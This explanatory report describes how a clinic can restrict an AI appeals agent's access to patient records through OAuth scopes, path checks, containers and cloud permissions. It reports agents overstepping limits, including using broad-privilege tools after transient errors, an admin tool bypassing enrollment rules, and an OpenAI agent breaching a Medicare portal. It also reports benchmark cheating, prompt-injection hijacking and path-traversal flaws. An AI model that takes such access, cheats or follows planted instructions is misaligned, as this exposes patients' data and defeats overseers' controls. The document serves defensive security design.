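An agent can take unnecessary access without breaking any rule. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had six tools that the model was free to use, any of which could complete the task. Three had narrow permissions and three had broad ones. The first call to a narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call to the same tool succeeded, so a model could finish without broad access by trying again. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model used a broad tool within five turns before it had tried all the narrow ones.

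Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9 percent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. In the healthcare scenarios, the rates ranged from 1.5 percent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.6 percent for Qwen3-8B. Across all industries, the scenarios most like the appeals agent's work are those in which the broad tool exposes more data than the task requires. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool in 10.1 percent of these, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet in 1 percent.

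Agents turned to broad tools much more often after temporary errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in 5 scenarios, but switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. In another case, Qwen3-4B had to enroll a student in a biology course. The enrollment service was briefly unavailable and returned a message to retry. The agent instead used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrollment rules, and reported that the student was enrolled.

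The appeals agent could do something similar if the clinic gave it one tool that read a single claim's files and another that searched the whole drive. If the first tool timed out, the agent might search the drive for the patient's name, and the server would record the search as an authorized call.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the use of broad tools by prompting models to prefer narrow tools and to retry at the same level before using broader ones. The prompt lowered the rate of broad tool use, but the effect weakened once narrow tools had failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's use of broad tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

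Training aimed specifically at choosing narrow tools worked much better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27.0 percent with almost no loss on tests of general ability. This is useful progress for a model developer, but a clinic can't rely on a model that still takes unnecessary access in more than a quarter of scenarios. The rates come from simulations in which the narrow tools always failed at first, so a clinic with reliable systems should see less unnecessary access. A clinic can also remove the choice by leaving the broad tool off the server.

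### Whether newer models make server limits unnecessary

The models in both studies are old by December 2026 standards, and some of the more capable ones in Yang's study did much better than the rest. A clinic might therefore expect instructions to be enough for a current model.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on December 1, 2026, gives this argument some support. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网.

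But recent models still differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A clinic's vendor often chooses the model, and may switch to a cheaper one without changing the prompt.

The test also measures cheating, not access to data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary as cheating, so the test is somewhat relevant to access limits. But an agent could do well on it and still read too many patient files, because reading a second patient's notes to write a better letter need not involve cheating.

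The tracker's prompt injection test is closer to the appeals agent's situation, because the agent reads letters from outside the clinic. 东方财富网 reports that the chance of hijacking a model across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) tested whether 22 frontier models follow a prohibition. Each model attempted 23 cybersecurity exercises under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate was 33.0 percent without such instructions and 8.5 percent with the strictest prompt. Even with that prompt, eight models passed exercises by cheating, and the prompt increased the cheating rate in four models.

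The models also changed how they cheated. They searched the web less for published solutions and did more probing of the systems that ran the exercises. These tasks reward breaking into things, so a billing agent may be less inclined to look for another way in. Still, a prompt that forbids one route can push an agent toward another that the prompt's author didn't think of.

### The Medicare portal breach

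Limits enforced outside the model can fail too. The OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026 got past restrictions on the server.

Documents the Australian government released in November give a fairly clear timeline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On June 19 it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then exploited a flaw in a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server.

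OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said in September that there was no evidence of access to personal information, although investigations were continuing. Coker describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive. What the agency stored there probably limited the harm more than any restriction on the agent did.

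The breach is weak evidence about whether instructions work, since this agent lacked the normal safeguards. But a clinic can prepare for a similar failure by giving its tool server a narrow credential, so that a flaw in the server's checks exposes only the open denials and not the entire drive. It should also block the agent's network access to systems the task doesn't require.

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI had documented it internally by August 12, 54 days later, and notified Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach. A clinic that depends on its vendor to report a similar incident could wait as long, so it should review its own server's logs, including refused calls.

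### Where instructions help

Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that isn't told its limits can find them only by trial and error. It may request the patient's full chart, be refused, then try to search the drive and be refused again. Each attempt takes time, costs money and adds useless text to the context. A few sentences in the prompt can prevent most of these attempts, as the allowlist did for Llama in Uppala's experiment. If the server also enforces the limit, it refuses the remaining forbidden calls before they disclose any data, and these calls are easier to spot in the log when there are few of them.

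The instructions can be short if the agent has few tools. Uppala estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to every request. The appeals agent needs perhaps four tools, which the clinic can describe in a short paragraph.

A prompt can also state limits that a server can't easily enforce. The server can restrict the agent to one patient's therapy notes, but it can't easily filter out sentences that are irrelevant to the denial. The clinic can tell the agent to quote only passages that show what therapy the patient tried and when, and the clerk can check the draft against that instruction.

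The wording of refusals may also matter. In Yang's study, models often turned to broader tools after errors that looked temporary. A server that replies "outside the scope of this appeal; ask the clerk" gives an agent less reason to keep trying than one that returns a generic connection error. But Yang and colleagues didn't test permanent refusals, and the agent in the Medicare case kept looking for data after its first attempts failed.

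## Whose credentials the server uses and what they permit

Before the appeals agent can read a denial letter, the tool server checks whether the agent's client may make the call, and the shared drive checks whether the tool server may open the file. The two checks use different credentials, and the server's account on the drive sets the outer limit on which files the agent can reach through the server.

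### The clerk's account, a shared account or the agent's own

The server can use the credentials of the person using the agent, a service account shared by the whole billing department, or an account created for the agent. The table assumes the clinic lets billing clerks read only the open denials. It includes a doctor because many organizations run agents under clinicians' identities.

| Account the server uses | What the appeals agent could reach | Name in the log of the drive or record system |
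|---|---|---|
| The clerk's | 1,200 open denials and anything else she can open | The clerk, even for files only the agent opened |
| A doctor's | Up to 40,000 patients' records, with the doctor's power to change them | The doctor |
| Shared service account | Every file on the drive, whoever is asking | The service account, for every clerk and every agent |
| The agent's own | Whatever the clinic grants it, such as the open denials | The agent, but not the clerk who started it |

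Using the clerk's own access solves the confused deputy problem, because the agent couldn't open a cardiology file for a clerk who handles only orthopedic claims. The agent also loses its access when she leaves and the clinic closes her account. But she has far more access than one appeal requires, and the log doesn't distinguish her work from the agent's.

A doctor's login is much riskier. Suppose the therapy notes are missing from the drive, and a doctor helps by logging the agent in to the health record system as herself. The clinic can't predict which patients she will treat, so her account can open almost all of its 40,000 charts. The record system checks the account and not the purpose, so the agent gets the same access for a billing appeal that she would have in an emergency. It can also order drugs or edit notes if she can, and only its instructions restrict how it uses that access.

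A doctor can give an agent less access than she has. If the record system supports limited tokens, she can approve one that lets the agent read notes but not prescribe. The agent can then do only what both her account and the token permit. If she instead shares her password or an open session, the agent gets all of her access.

Shared service accounts are popular because an administrator sets up only one password, the agent can work overnight, and nothing breaks when an employee leaves. But the drive can't distinguish between the people behind the account. To find out who asked for a file, an investigator has to match the drive's access times against the tool server's own log, if the server kept one.

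An account for the agent takes more work to create, and someone has to remember to close it, but it lets the clinic set limits for the job instead of inheriting a person's. It doesn't solve the confused deputy problem by itself, because an agent account that covers all open denials would still let the orthopedic clerk see cardiology denials. The server should therefore also check what the clerk may see and log her name alongside the agent's.

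### How the client gets a token

The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules cover the check between the client and the tool server. They build on OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving a program limited access without giving it the user's password. The program receives an access token that lists its permissions, called OAuth scopes. A clinic can name its own scopes, such as "denials:read" for reading denial files. The clinic's login system is the authorization server, which issues the tokens.

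Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, the exchange for claim 0417 could go as follows. The client sends its first request without a token. The server refuses it and lists the scopes the client needs:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="denials:read claims:status"
```

The full header would also give the address of a document that identifies the login system. The client opens a browser window there and requests the two scopes. The clerk logs in and approves, and the login system issues a signed token. Its main contents, slightly simplified, might be:

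```
{"sub":"clerk-12", "client_id":"appeals-agent",
 "aud":"billing-tool-server",
 "scope":"denials:read claims:status",
 "claim":"0417", "exp":"10:15"}
```

The first line identifies the clerk and the program acting for her. "Aud" (audience) identifies the only server that should accept the token, and "exp" is when the token expires. The clinic added the claim number field. The specification doesn't cover how a login system works internally, so the clinic would have to arrange for its claims software to supply the number when the clerk opens the appeal. The login system signs the token, so the server can detect any later change to the number.

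The client attaches the token to every request. The agent reads the letter and the therapy notes, checks the claim's status and writes a draft. When it tries to save the draft, the server refuses again, because the token doesn't include permission to write:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="drafts:write",
    error_description="Saving a draft requires drafts:write"
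```

The client can respond with step-up authorization. It adds "drafts:write" to the scopes it has already requested and sends the clerk back to the login system. If she approves, the client receives a new token with all three scopes and repeats the call. Under the specification, clients should retry only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

The client handles all of this without the model, but the model's calls can trigger it. Suppose a planted line in a denial letter tells the agent to fetch a patient's cardiology records. If the server replies with "insufficient_scope" and names the missing permission, the client may ask the clerk to approve it. She has just approved a similar request to save the draft, so she may well approve this one too. The server should reserve that response for permissions an appeal might need, and can otherwise return an ordinary refusal that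 names no scope.

### Why a token should work on only one server

When the client requests a token, it must name the tool server the token is for. Each server must reject tokens issued for any other server, so an attacker who steals a token from the clinic's scheduling server can't use it on the billing server.

Whether a token is limited to one server depends partly on the login system. The specification requires clients to name the server they want a token for, even if the login system doesn't support this. A login system without that support may issue tokens with no audience or with the same audience for every server. The clinic can test this by sending a scheduling token to the billing server and checking that the server refuses it.

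A tool server must not forward the client's token to another system. Developers call this token passthrough. It is tempting because the billing server already has a token that identifies the clerk, and the claims system needs to identify who is making the request.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. The claims system would have to accept tokens issued for a different program, so an attacker who compromised one service could use its tokens on the others. A client with such a token could also bypass the tool server's checks and rate limits by calling the claims system directly. The claims system's log could list the wrong source for a request, because nothing in the token shows that the tool server forwarded it.

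Because of the ban, the tool server needs a separate credential for the claims system. It can ask the clerk to approve its access there and get a credential that represents her, or it can use a service account. The protocol permits both, so a server can follow every rule about client tokens and still open the drive with an account that covers all 40,000 patients.

Getting a separate token for each user also creates a security risk. Suppose the tool server uses one fixed ID whenever it asks an outside document service for access, and lets new clients register themselves. The clerk approves the server's access once, and the document service records her approval in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers his own client and sends her a link. When she clicks it, the document service finds the cookie and skips the approval page. The attacker receives a code, exchanges it for a token, and uses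 the tool server as if he were the clerk. To prevent this, the guidance requires such a server to record which clients each user has approved, and to get the user's approval for any new client before it contacts the outside service.

### Gaps in the protocol's protection

Authorization is optional in the protocol, so a server can support the protocol without requiring tokens. This makes sense for a server that looks up public holidays. But if the clinic's billing server doesn't require tokens, anyone who can reach it over the network can use the server's account on the drive. The clinic should check that the server rejects requests without a token.

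The token procedure also doesn't apply to most servers that run on the user's own computer. These typically exchange messages with the client through standard input and output (STDIO), and the Model Context Protocol specification advises them to take credentials from their environment instead, the settings a program receives when it starts. If those settings include the password to the department's service account, the agent has that account's full access from its first call. The server never sends a 401 response, the clerk never sees a list of permissions, and the password may remain valid for years.

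A local server can be as safe as a remote one. The clinic can give it a credential that gives access only to the open denials, and the operating system can restrict which files it reads. But the clinic has to set up both on each clerk's computer, so one remote server is easier to control.

#### Clients that request everything

A server should list the necessary scopes in its 401 response, but it doesn't have to. If it leaves them out, the client requests every scope the server advertises in its public description. If the server advertises none, the client requests access without naming any scopes, and the login system's defaults determine what access the client gets.

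The protocol's maintainers defend this rule by arguing that a general-purpose client has too little information about a server to choose scopes. It can't determine whether an appeal requires "claims:status," so it requests every advertised scope and leaves the choice to the login system and the user. The maintainers intend the advertised list to contain only the scopes that basic use requires, and in their guidance they call it a mistake to publish every possible scope there.

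The rule works if the server's developer has kept the list short. Otherwise it relies on the clerk to remove unneeded permissions. She is unlikely to remove any, even if the page lets her, because the names are unfamiliar and she wants to get on with her appeal. The clinic can avoid the problem by listing scopes in the 401 response and setting a maximum for the appeals agent in its login system.

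#### Access that grows during a task

Step-up authorization adds permissions but never removes them. The next table shows a longer version of the appeal, in which the agent also looks up therapy dates and searches for an email from the insurer.

| What the agent does | New scopes | Scopes in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the letter and checks the claim | denials:read, claims:status | 2 |
| Saves a first draft | drafts:write | 3 |
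| Looks up therapy dates | schedule:read | 4 |
| Searches for the insurer's email | mail:read | 5 |
| Saves the final draft | None | 5 |

The last step needs one permission, but the token includes five. If the client keeps the token for the next appeal, the agent starts that appeal with access to the schedule and the mailbox, whether or not it needs them. Anyone who steals the token gets all five permissions.

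Keeping the old scopes spares the clerk from having to approve the same permissions repeatedly. If the second token contained only "drafts:write," the agent could save its draft but no longer reread the denial letter. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, notes that agents' tasks can involve several systems, run for a long time and need more privileges as new information arrives.

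Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, the client combines existing scopes with new ones. The previous version instead recommended that servers repeat the relevant existing scopes in their 403 responses. A server therefore can't keep the client's list from growing by sending a short one. The client combines all the scopes it has requested, which may include some that the clerk or the login system refused. Read literally, the rule has the client request those again at the next step-up, although the security guidance advises clients to remember recent refusals.

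The login system is the best place to stop this, because it is allowed to grant fewer scopes than a client requests. The clinic could allow the appeals agent "denials:read," "claims:status" and "drafts:write" and have the login system refuse any other scope automatically, without asking the clerk to decide. A person would then have to find any email that an appeal depends on.

#### Scopes that are too broad for the task

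Even a short list of scopes can permit too much. The scope "denials:read" doesn't limit which denials the agent can read, so by itself it gives the agent access to all 1,200. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists "treating claimed scopes in token as sufficient without server-side authorization logic" as a common mistake. The server has to check both the scope and whether the file requested in each call matches the claim number in the token.

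The same applies to identifiers that the server creates, such as a number for each saved draft. If the server accepts any valid number, another clerk's agent could open the draft by guessing its number. The guidance is not to treat such a number as proof of identity. It recommends that the server generate random numbers that are hard to guess and link each one to the user named in the verified token.

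A clinic could instead put the claim number in the scope's name, for example "denials:read:0417." The protocol would allow this, because its specification lets a server work out the required scopes from the details of a request. But it would create 1,200 scopes for the current denials alone, and the login system would still need a rule about who may request each one. A separate field for the claim number is easier to manage.

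### Short-lived tokens

The protocol's maintainers recommend short-lived access tokens to limit the damage if one leaks. A thief who steals a token at a random point in its life can use it for half of that life on average, which is four hours for a token that lasts an eight-hour working day and seven and a half minutes for one that lasts 15 minutes.

Even in seven and a half minutes, a program reading two files a second could read 900 of the 1,200 open denials. In four hours, it could read 28,800 files if the token covered the whole drive. A short lifetime helps most against a thief who finds the token in an old log, because it will probably have expired by then. Limiting the token to claim 0417 matters more against an attacker who is already inside the clinic's systems.

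Short token lifetimes also limit how long an agent keeps access after its task ends. Many servers verify a token by checking its signature and expiry time, without contacting the login system. If the clerk closes the appeal at 10:02 and the token expires at 10:15, the agent can keep reading for another 13 minutes. The server could instead check each call with the login system, but this delays every call and stops the agent whenever the login system is down.

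The main drawback of short token lifetimes is interruption. When a token expires in the middle of an appeal, the server returns another 401 response and the client has to get a new token. It can do this without the clerk if it has a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that can be exchanged for new access tokens. But a thief who steals a refresh token and can use it as the client would can also get new access tokens, which removes some of the benefit of short lifetimes. An agent probably takes a few minutes to draft an appeal, so the clinic could do without refresh tokens and make access tokens last slightly longer than drafting usually takes.

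### A new token for each appeal

The clinic can stop permissions from carrying over between appeals by issuing a new token for each one. When the clerk opens claim 0417, the login system issues a token with that claim number and the scopes an appeal requires. When she moves on to claim 0582, the client discards the old token and gets another. If the agent follows an instruction planted in one letter, it then can't use permissions from an earlier appeal. The server can also log the clerk, the agent and the claim for every call.

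The added work depends on how often the clerk has to approve access. In the exchange above, she approved it twice, once at the start and once to save the draft. If each approval takes 20 seconds, two per appeal would take more than 13 hours across the 1,200 open denials. *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (Jia and Peng, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, describes the same problem for agents that use several protected systems. Each missing scope triggers another round of login and consent, which tires users and slows the agent down. This fatigue is also a security problem, because a clerk who approves dozens of requests a day will soon stop reading them.

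Appeals are predictable enough to avoid most of this. Nearly all of them need the same three permissions, so the login system can grant all three at the start. This goes slightly against adding permissions only when the agent needs them, but the extra risk is small because the agent can only write drafts for one claim a few minutes before it needs to. The clerk is already logged in, so the clinic can treat her opening the appeal as approval and issue the token without showing her another page.

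An optional addition to the protocol removes the separate approvals for larger organizations. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how an administrator approves a tool server once for the whole organization, and employees get access when they log in. The organization's identity provider, which manages staff accounts, decides who gets access and records those decisions in one place. Okta was the first identity provider to support the addition, and the first tool servers to do so included those of Asana, Atlassian and Figma, which make general office and design products.

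This access has a drawback for hospitals because it follows employees' existing groups and roles. An agent that a doctor uses could receive access suited to a doctor, and she would not see a consent page that might have made her hesitate. A hospital can create a narrower group for appeals work, but to limit the agent to one claim, it would also need to add the claim number to the token.

A token for a single appeal limits what the agent can request from the tool server, but not what the server can access on the drive. The clinic also has to restrict the server's own account, which it can do folder by folder on a shared drive.

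## Limiting file access to named folders

To limit an agent to certain folders, the tool server must check on each call whether the requested file is actually in one of them. Reading the path isn't enough, because a path can lead somewhere other than where it appears to.

The path "Denials/claim-0417/../claim-0582/letter.pdf" starts in the right patient's folder, but ".." means "go up one level," so it leads to another patient's letter. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that redirects to a file or folder elsewhere, and the path doesn't show that it is a link. An absolute path, which starts from the top of the file system, can bypass the permitted folder. Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, which documents the path checks in the protocol's official Python kit, warns that if a Python program joins "/data" to "/etc/passwd," the result is "/etc/passwd."

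### Checking a path

In the pseudocode below, the shared drive is at "/billing," and the server fills in the claim number from the access token, so the model can't change the list of folders.

```
allowed = { "/billing/Denials/claim-0417": [read],
            "/billing/Drafts/claim-0417":  [read, write] }

open_for_agent(path, operation):
    if path is absolute: refuse
    target = true_location("/billing/" + path)
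    for each folder in allowed:
        if parts(target) start with parts(folder):
            if operation not in allowed[folder]: refuse
            return open_beneath(folder, target, operation)
    refuse
```

The "true_location" function resolves every ".." and link to find the file's actual location on the drive. The "parts" function splits a path at its slashes, so the server compares whole folder names rather than just strings of letters. The "open_beneath" function has the operating system open the file only if it is still inside the folder at that moment. If a request matches no folder, the server refuses it at the last line.

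Here is what happens to three requests from the appeals agent:

| Request | True location | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read Denials/claim-0417/letter.pdf | The same path, under /billing | The server opens the letter |
| Read Denials/claim-0417/notes.pdf, a link a clerk made to the therapy notes | /billing/Records/patient-2291/pt-notes.pdf | The server refuses, because the notes are outside both folders |
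| Save a draft as Denials/claim-0417/appeal.docx | The same path, under /billing | The server refuses, because the agent may only read in that folder |

Blocking the therapy notes is inconvenient because the agent needs them, but the server can't distinguish the clerk's well-meant link from one an attacker made. The clinic can copy the notes into the claim's folder when she opens the appeal, or add that one file to the allowed list.

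The draft is simpler to handle, because the server can tell the agent to save it in "Drafts/claim-0417" instead. A new file has no true location yet, so the server must resolve the folder that will contain it. This special case caused one of the flaws described below.

The server checks the path before it opens the file, and in between, someone could replace part of the path with a link. In *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, an article for Go programmers, Neil (2025) explains that resolving all links beforehand doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can add a new one after the check. The attacker may not need an account on the drive, because a program that unpacks an archive can create a link stored inside it, as in an example Neil gives. A clinic that automatically unpacks insurers' zip files into its claim folders could create a link this way.

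To close the gap, the operating system must check the path as it opens the file. On Linux, the RESOLVE_BENEATH setting makes the attempt fail if any part of the path leads out of a given folder, according to the manual page *openat2(2)*. Go has offered a similar protection since version 1.24, os.Root, which keeps the permitted folder open and finds every file relative to it. The Python kit's "safe_join" function resolves the path and compares it with the permitted folder, but according to its documentation, the result holds only at the moment of the check. If other programs may be changing the folder, the developer should add one of the operating system's protections.

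Neil notes that even os.Root doesn't stop at mount points, which are places where an administrator has attached another drive or folder inside the permitted one. Ordinary users can't create mount points, so the clinic only has to make sure that its own administrators don't attach anything inside "Denials."

### Two flaws in the reference Filesystem server

The Model Context Protocol project publishes a reference Filesystem server for developers to use or copy. The administrator gives it a list of allowed folders, and it is supposed to refuse access to anything outside them. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found two ways around that limit, reported both on March 30, 2025, and described them in *EscapeRoute*. Anthropic, which created the protocol, fixed them on July 1 in version 2025.7.1.

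The vulnerability CVE-2025-53110 arose because the server checked whether the text of the requested path began with the text of an allowed folder's path. If "/billing/Denials" was on the list, the server would also have allowed access to "/billing/Denials-closed," a different folder. Comparing whole folder names, as the pseudocode does, fixes this.

CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links. The server followed each link to its target and raised an error if the target was outside the allowed folders. But the code that handled this error was meant for files that don't exist yet, so it checked only the folder containing the requested path. Because the link itself was in an allowed folder, the server approved the request. The fix is to reject any request whose target is outside the allowed folders, and to use the folder check only when the file doesn't exist.

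Vulnerability databases rate the severity of the link flaw differently. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) scores it 7.3 out of 10 under version 4 of the standard scoring system, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) scores it 9.6 under version 3.1. For a clinic, the effect would have depended on what else the server's account could open.

In Beber's tests, Claude pointed out that it had accessed a folder outside the allowed list and suggested that this might be a security vulnerability, but only after the server had carried out the request. If the folder had held patient files, they would already have been disclosed.

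Similar mistakes turned up in the reference server for Git, a program that tracks changes to files. An administrator could restrict the server to one project folder, but the check was incomplete, so a request could reach other locations. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that a server must check the same resolved path that the underlying tool will use. If the two interpret a path differently, the tool opens a different file from the one the check approved.

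*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes another flaw in the Git server. One of its operations took a project folder and a list of files, but the server didn't check that the files were in the project. The server's developers fixed this in January 2026 by having the Git program itself do the work, since it rejects files outside the project. A tool for the appeals agent could have the same problem if it accepted a claim folder and a separate list of attachments. The server has to check every argument that can contain a path.

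Huang and colleagues also looked for such problems in 4,292 other tool servers by having a language model examine their code. The model flagged possible flaws in 2,818 of them, or 66 percent. Of its 10,304 warnings, 36 percent concerned missing path checks and 62 percent concerned checks that an attacker might get around. These warnings are not confirmed flaws. The sample consists of open-source servers that run on a user's own computer, so commercial products for hospitals could be better or worse.

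Huang and colleagues ran selected servers and confirmed 150 cases in which a tool accessed files it should not have. In 38 of these, the code contained an explicit check that failed. The official TypeScript kit has no built-in path check, which may explain why developers who use it often write faulty ones. A clinic that commissions its own server should have the developers use an established path-checking function instead of writing their own.

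### Containers and restricted accounts

A tool server on the clerk's computer normally runs with all of her permissions. Her client may ask her to approve each call, but Huang and colleagues point out that her approval doesn't limit which files the server process can open. If the path check fails, the agent can access everything she can.

A container gives a program access to only the files and network connections an administrator provides. Stacklok's *Filesystem MCP server guide* shows how to run the reference server in a container with a single folder attached and no network access. A faulty path check can't expose the rest of the drive, because it isn't in the container. The administrator can also make the folder read-only.

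Huang and colleagues tested this kind of limit on their 150 cases using a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system places on a program. In most cases, they planted a fake password outside the tool's proper folders and confirmed that a malicious call could retrieve it. They then turned on the sandbox and checked that an ordinary call still worked and that the malicious one failed. All 150 cases passed, but this isn't a success rate because Huang and colleagues included only cases that passed. The results still show that a sandbox can block attacks on many real flaws without blocking a tool's normal work.

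The clinic can get much of the same protection without a container by running the server under a separate operating-system account that can read "Denials" and write to "Drafts." The Model Context Protocol advises clients to start local servers with restricted access to files and the network, and to let users grant more access when a task needs it.

If an administrator attaches a whole network drive to the container, the container adds little protection. Some file servers also follow links themselves, so the tool server cannot detect that a file came from another folder. In that case, only the permissions of the account that connects to the drive protect against a link that leads outside the permitted folders.

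These outer limits usually allow more access than one appeal needs, since a container or an account would typically cover all of "Denials." The clinic could start a new container for each appeal and attach only the two folders for that claim. This would be safer, but it requires a program to start and stop the containers, and that program needs access to every claim's folder.

### Roots and what replaces them

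The Model Context Protocol has a feature called roots that lets a client tell a server which folders are relevant. When the server sends a request, the client returns a list of addresses such as "file:///billing/Denials/claim-0417." Model Context Protocol calls roots "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism," though a developer could easily mistake them for a limit. The protocol doesn't require servers to stay within the listed folders, so a server can still open any file its account can access.

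Model Context Protocol's maintainers deprecated roots in the July 28, 2026 version. They gave three reasons: few clients and servers used the feature, its meaning was vague because servers didn't have to respect it, and developers had more explicit ways to specify folders. Roots still work for now, but *Deprecated Features* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says new software should not adopt them. The maintainers may remove them as early as the first version released on or after July 28, 2027.

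No single feature replaces roots. Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots* tells developers to send the path as a tool argument, offer specific files as resources (items that a server makes available at fixed addresses), or name the folders in the server's own configuration. Of these, only the configuration can limit the agent's access. The server still has to check any path in a tool argument and any resource address that the client sends back.

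Clinics that use the reference Filesystem server should check how it gets its list of allowed folders. According to Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a copy of the server's instructions, the list can come from the command that starts the server or from the client's roots. If the server uses roots, the client, a program on the clerk's computer, helps decide what the server may open. Running the server in a container would limit this, since the client can't add a folder that the container doesn't have.

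### Confining an app in SharePoint or Google Drive

In cloud storage, the tool server requests a file from Microsoft or Google, which decides whether to release it, so the clinic doesn't have to write code that resolves links on a disk. The clinic still has to choose permissions that cover only the right files, and the usual permissions cover far too many.

In Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive, once an administrator approves the Files.Read.All permission for an app, the app can read every file the permission covers. Microsoft also offers "Selected" permissions, which give the app no access through administrator approval alone. Someone must also assign the app a role on a particular resource, and the app must present a token that contains the permission.

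| Permission | What the clinic can select |
|---|---|
| Sites.Selected | A whole site |
| Lists.SelectedOperations.Selected | One list or document library |
| ListItems.SelectedOperations.Selected | Single files, folders or list entries |
| Files.SelectedOperations.Selected | Single files or folders in a document library |

Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026) works through an example in which an administrator gives an app write access to one folder, "Critical Info." The app could work with everything in that folder but couldn't see the library's other folders or the site's other libraries, because SharePoint left them out of its responses. The app also couldn't search for the site, so the developer might have to put the site's identifier in the app's settings. The clinic could similarly give the appeals agent the read role on "Denials"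 and the write role on "Drafts."

A Selected permission restricts the app only if its token contains no broader permission. SharePoint applies every permission in the token, so an app that has both Files.SelectedOperations.Selected and Files.Read.All can read far more than the selected folder. This could easily happen if a developer used the broad permission for testing and nobody removed it. The clinic can check for this by having the tool server request a harmless test file from another folder.

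Some ready-made connectors require broad access. Merge's *Why are specific scopes needed for file storage integrations* lists Files.Read.All and Sites.Read.All among the permissions its connector needs for Microsoft, and the full "drive" scope for Google. By contrast, the Google Drive loader from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, requests the narrow drive.file scope by default. A clinic should ask which permissions a connector requires before buying it, since it may not be able to narrow them later.

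The app can access SharePoint on behalf of a signed-in user or on its own. When it acts for a user, SharePoint allows only what both the user and the app are permitted to do, which avoids the confused deputy problem. When it acts on its own, only the app's own permissions limit it. Microsoft recommends having the app act for a user where possible.

Google's drive.file scope gives an app access to "only the specific Google Drive files you use with this app," according to Google's *DriveScopes*, while drive.readonly covers all of the user's files. According to a Google definition quoted in the forum thread *Google Drive builtin app verification*, the app can use files that it created or that the user opened with it or chose in a file picker. The clerk could therefore pick the denial letter and the therapy notes for claim 0417, and the app would get those two files. Google's *Requesting Minimum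 Scopes* recommends this approach to developers who would otherwise ask for broad access.

For appeals, drive.file has two drawbacks. It lets the app edit and delete the files the clerk picks, so the tool server should offer only a read operation for denial letters. It also lets the app keep access to files she picked for earlier appeals, so the server still has to check which claim each file belongs to.

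The clinic could instead give the agent its own Google account, share only the "Denials" folder with that account, and use drive.readonly. "All files" would then mean every file that account can open. This would give the agent read-only access to one folder, but the drafts would need a separate permission.

### Inherited permissions and sharing links

Files and subfolders in a cloud folder normally inherit its permissions. This saves work, but it also gives the agent access to files nobody considered when setting the permission. If a clerk misfiles a psychotherapy note in "Denials," the agent can read it immediately. A permission on a whole SharePoint site also extends to any sites beneath it, as *Granular permissions for working with files, list items and lists* explains.

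Assigning an app to a single SharePoint folder breaks this inheritance for that folder. Later changes to the library's permissions may not reach it, so the clinic should check the folder separately when a clerk changes jobs. If an administrator removes an app's access to a whole library, the app also loses any access to individual files there, even access granted separately. So a clinic that wants to narrow the agent's access from a library to a folder should remove the library permission before granting access to the folder.

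Google Drive lets managers turn off inheritance for a sensitive folder inside a shared drive. Other people on the drive can still see that this "limited-access" folder exists and ask for access to it (Google, 2025). The folder's metadata, including its name, also remains visible (Google, *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*). A folder called "Maria Lopez, opioid program" would therefore reveal a diagnosis to an agent that couldn't open it, while a name like "Claim-0417" would reveal much less.

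Files the agent writes also inherit their folder's permissions. If the billing department has read access to "Drafts," everyone in the department can read the therapy history in a new appeal letter saved there.

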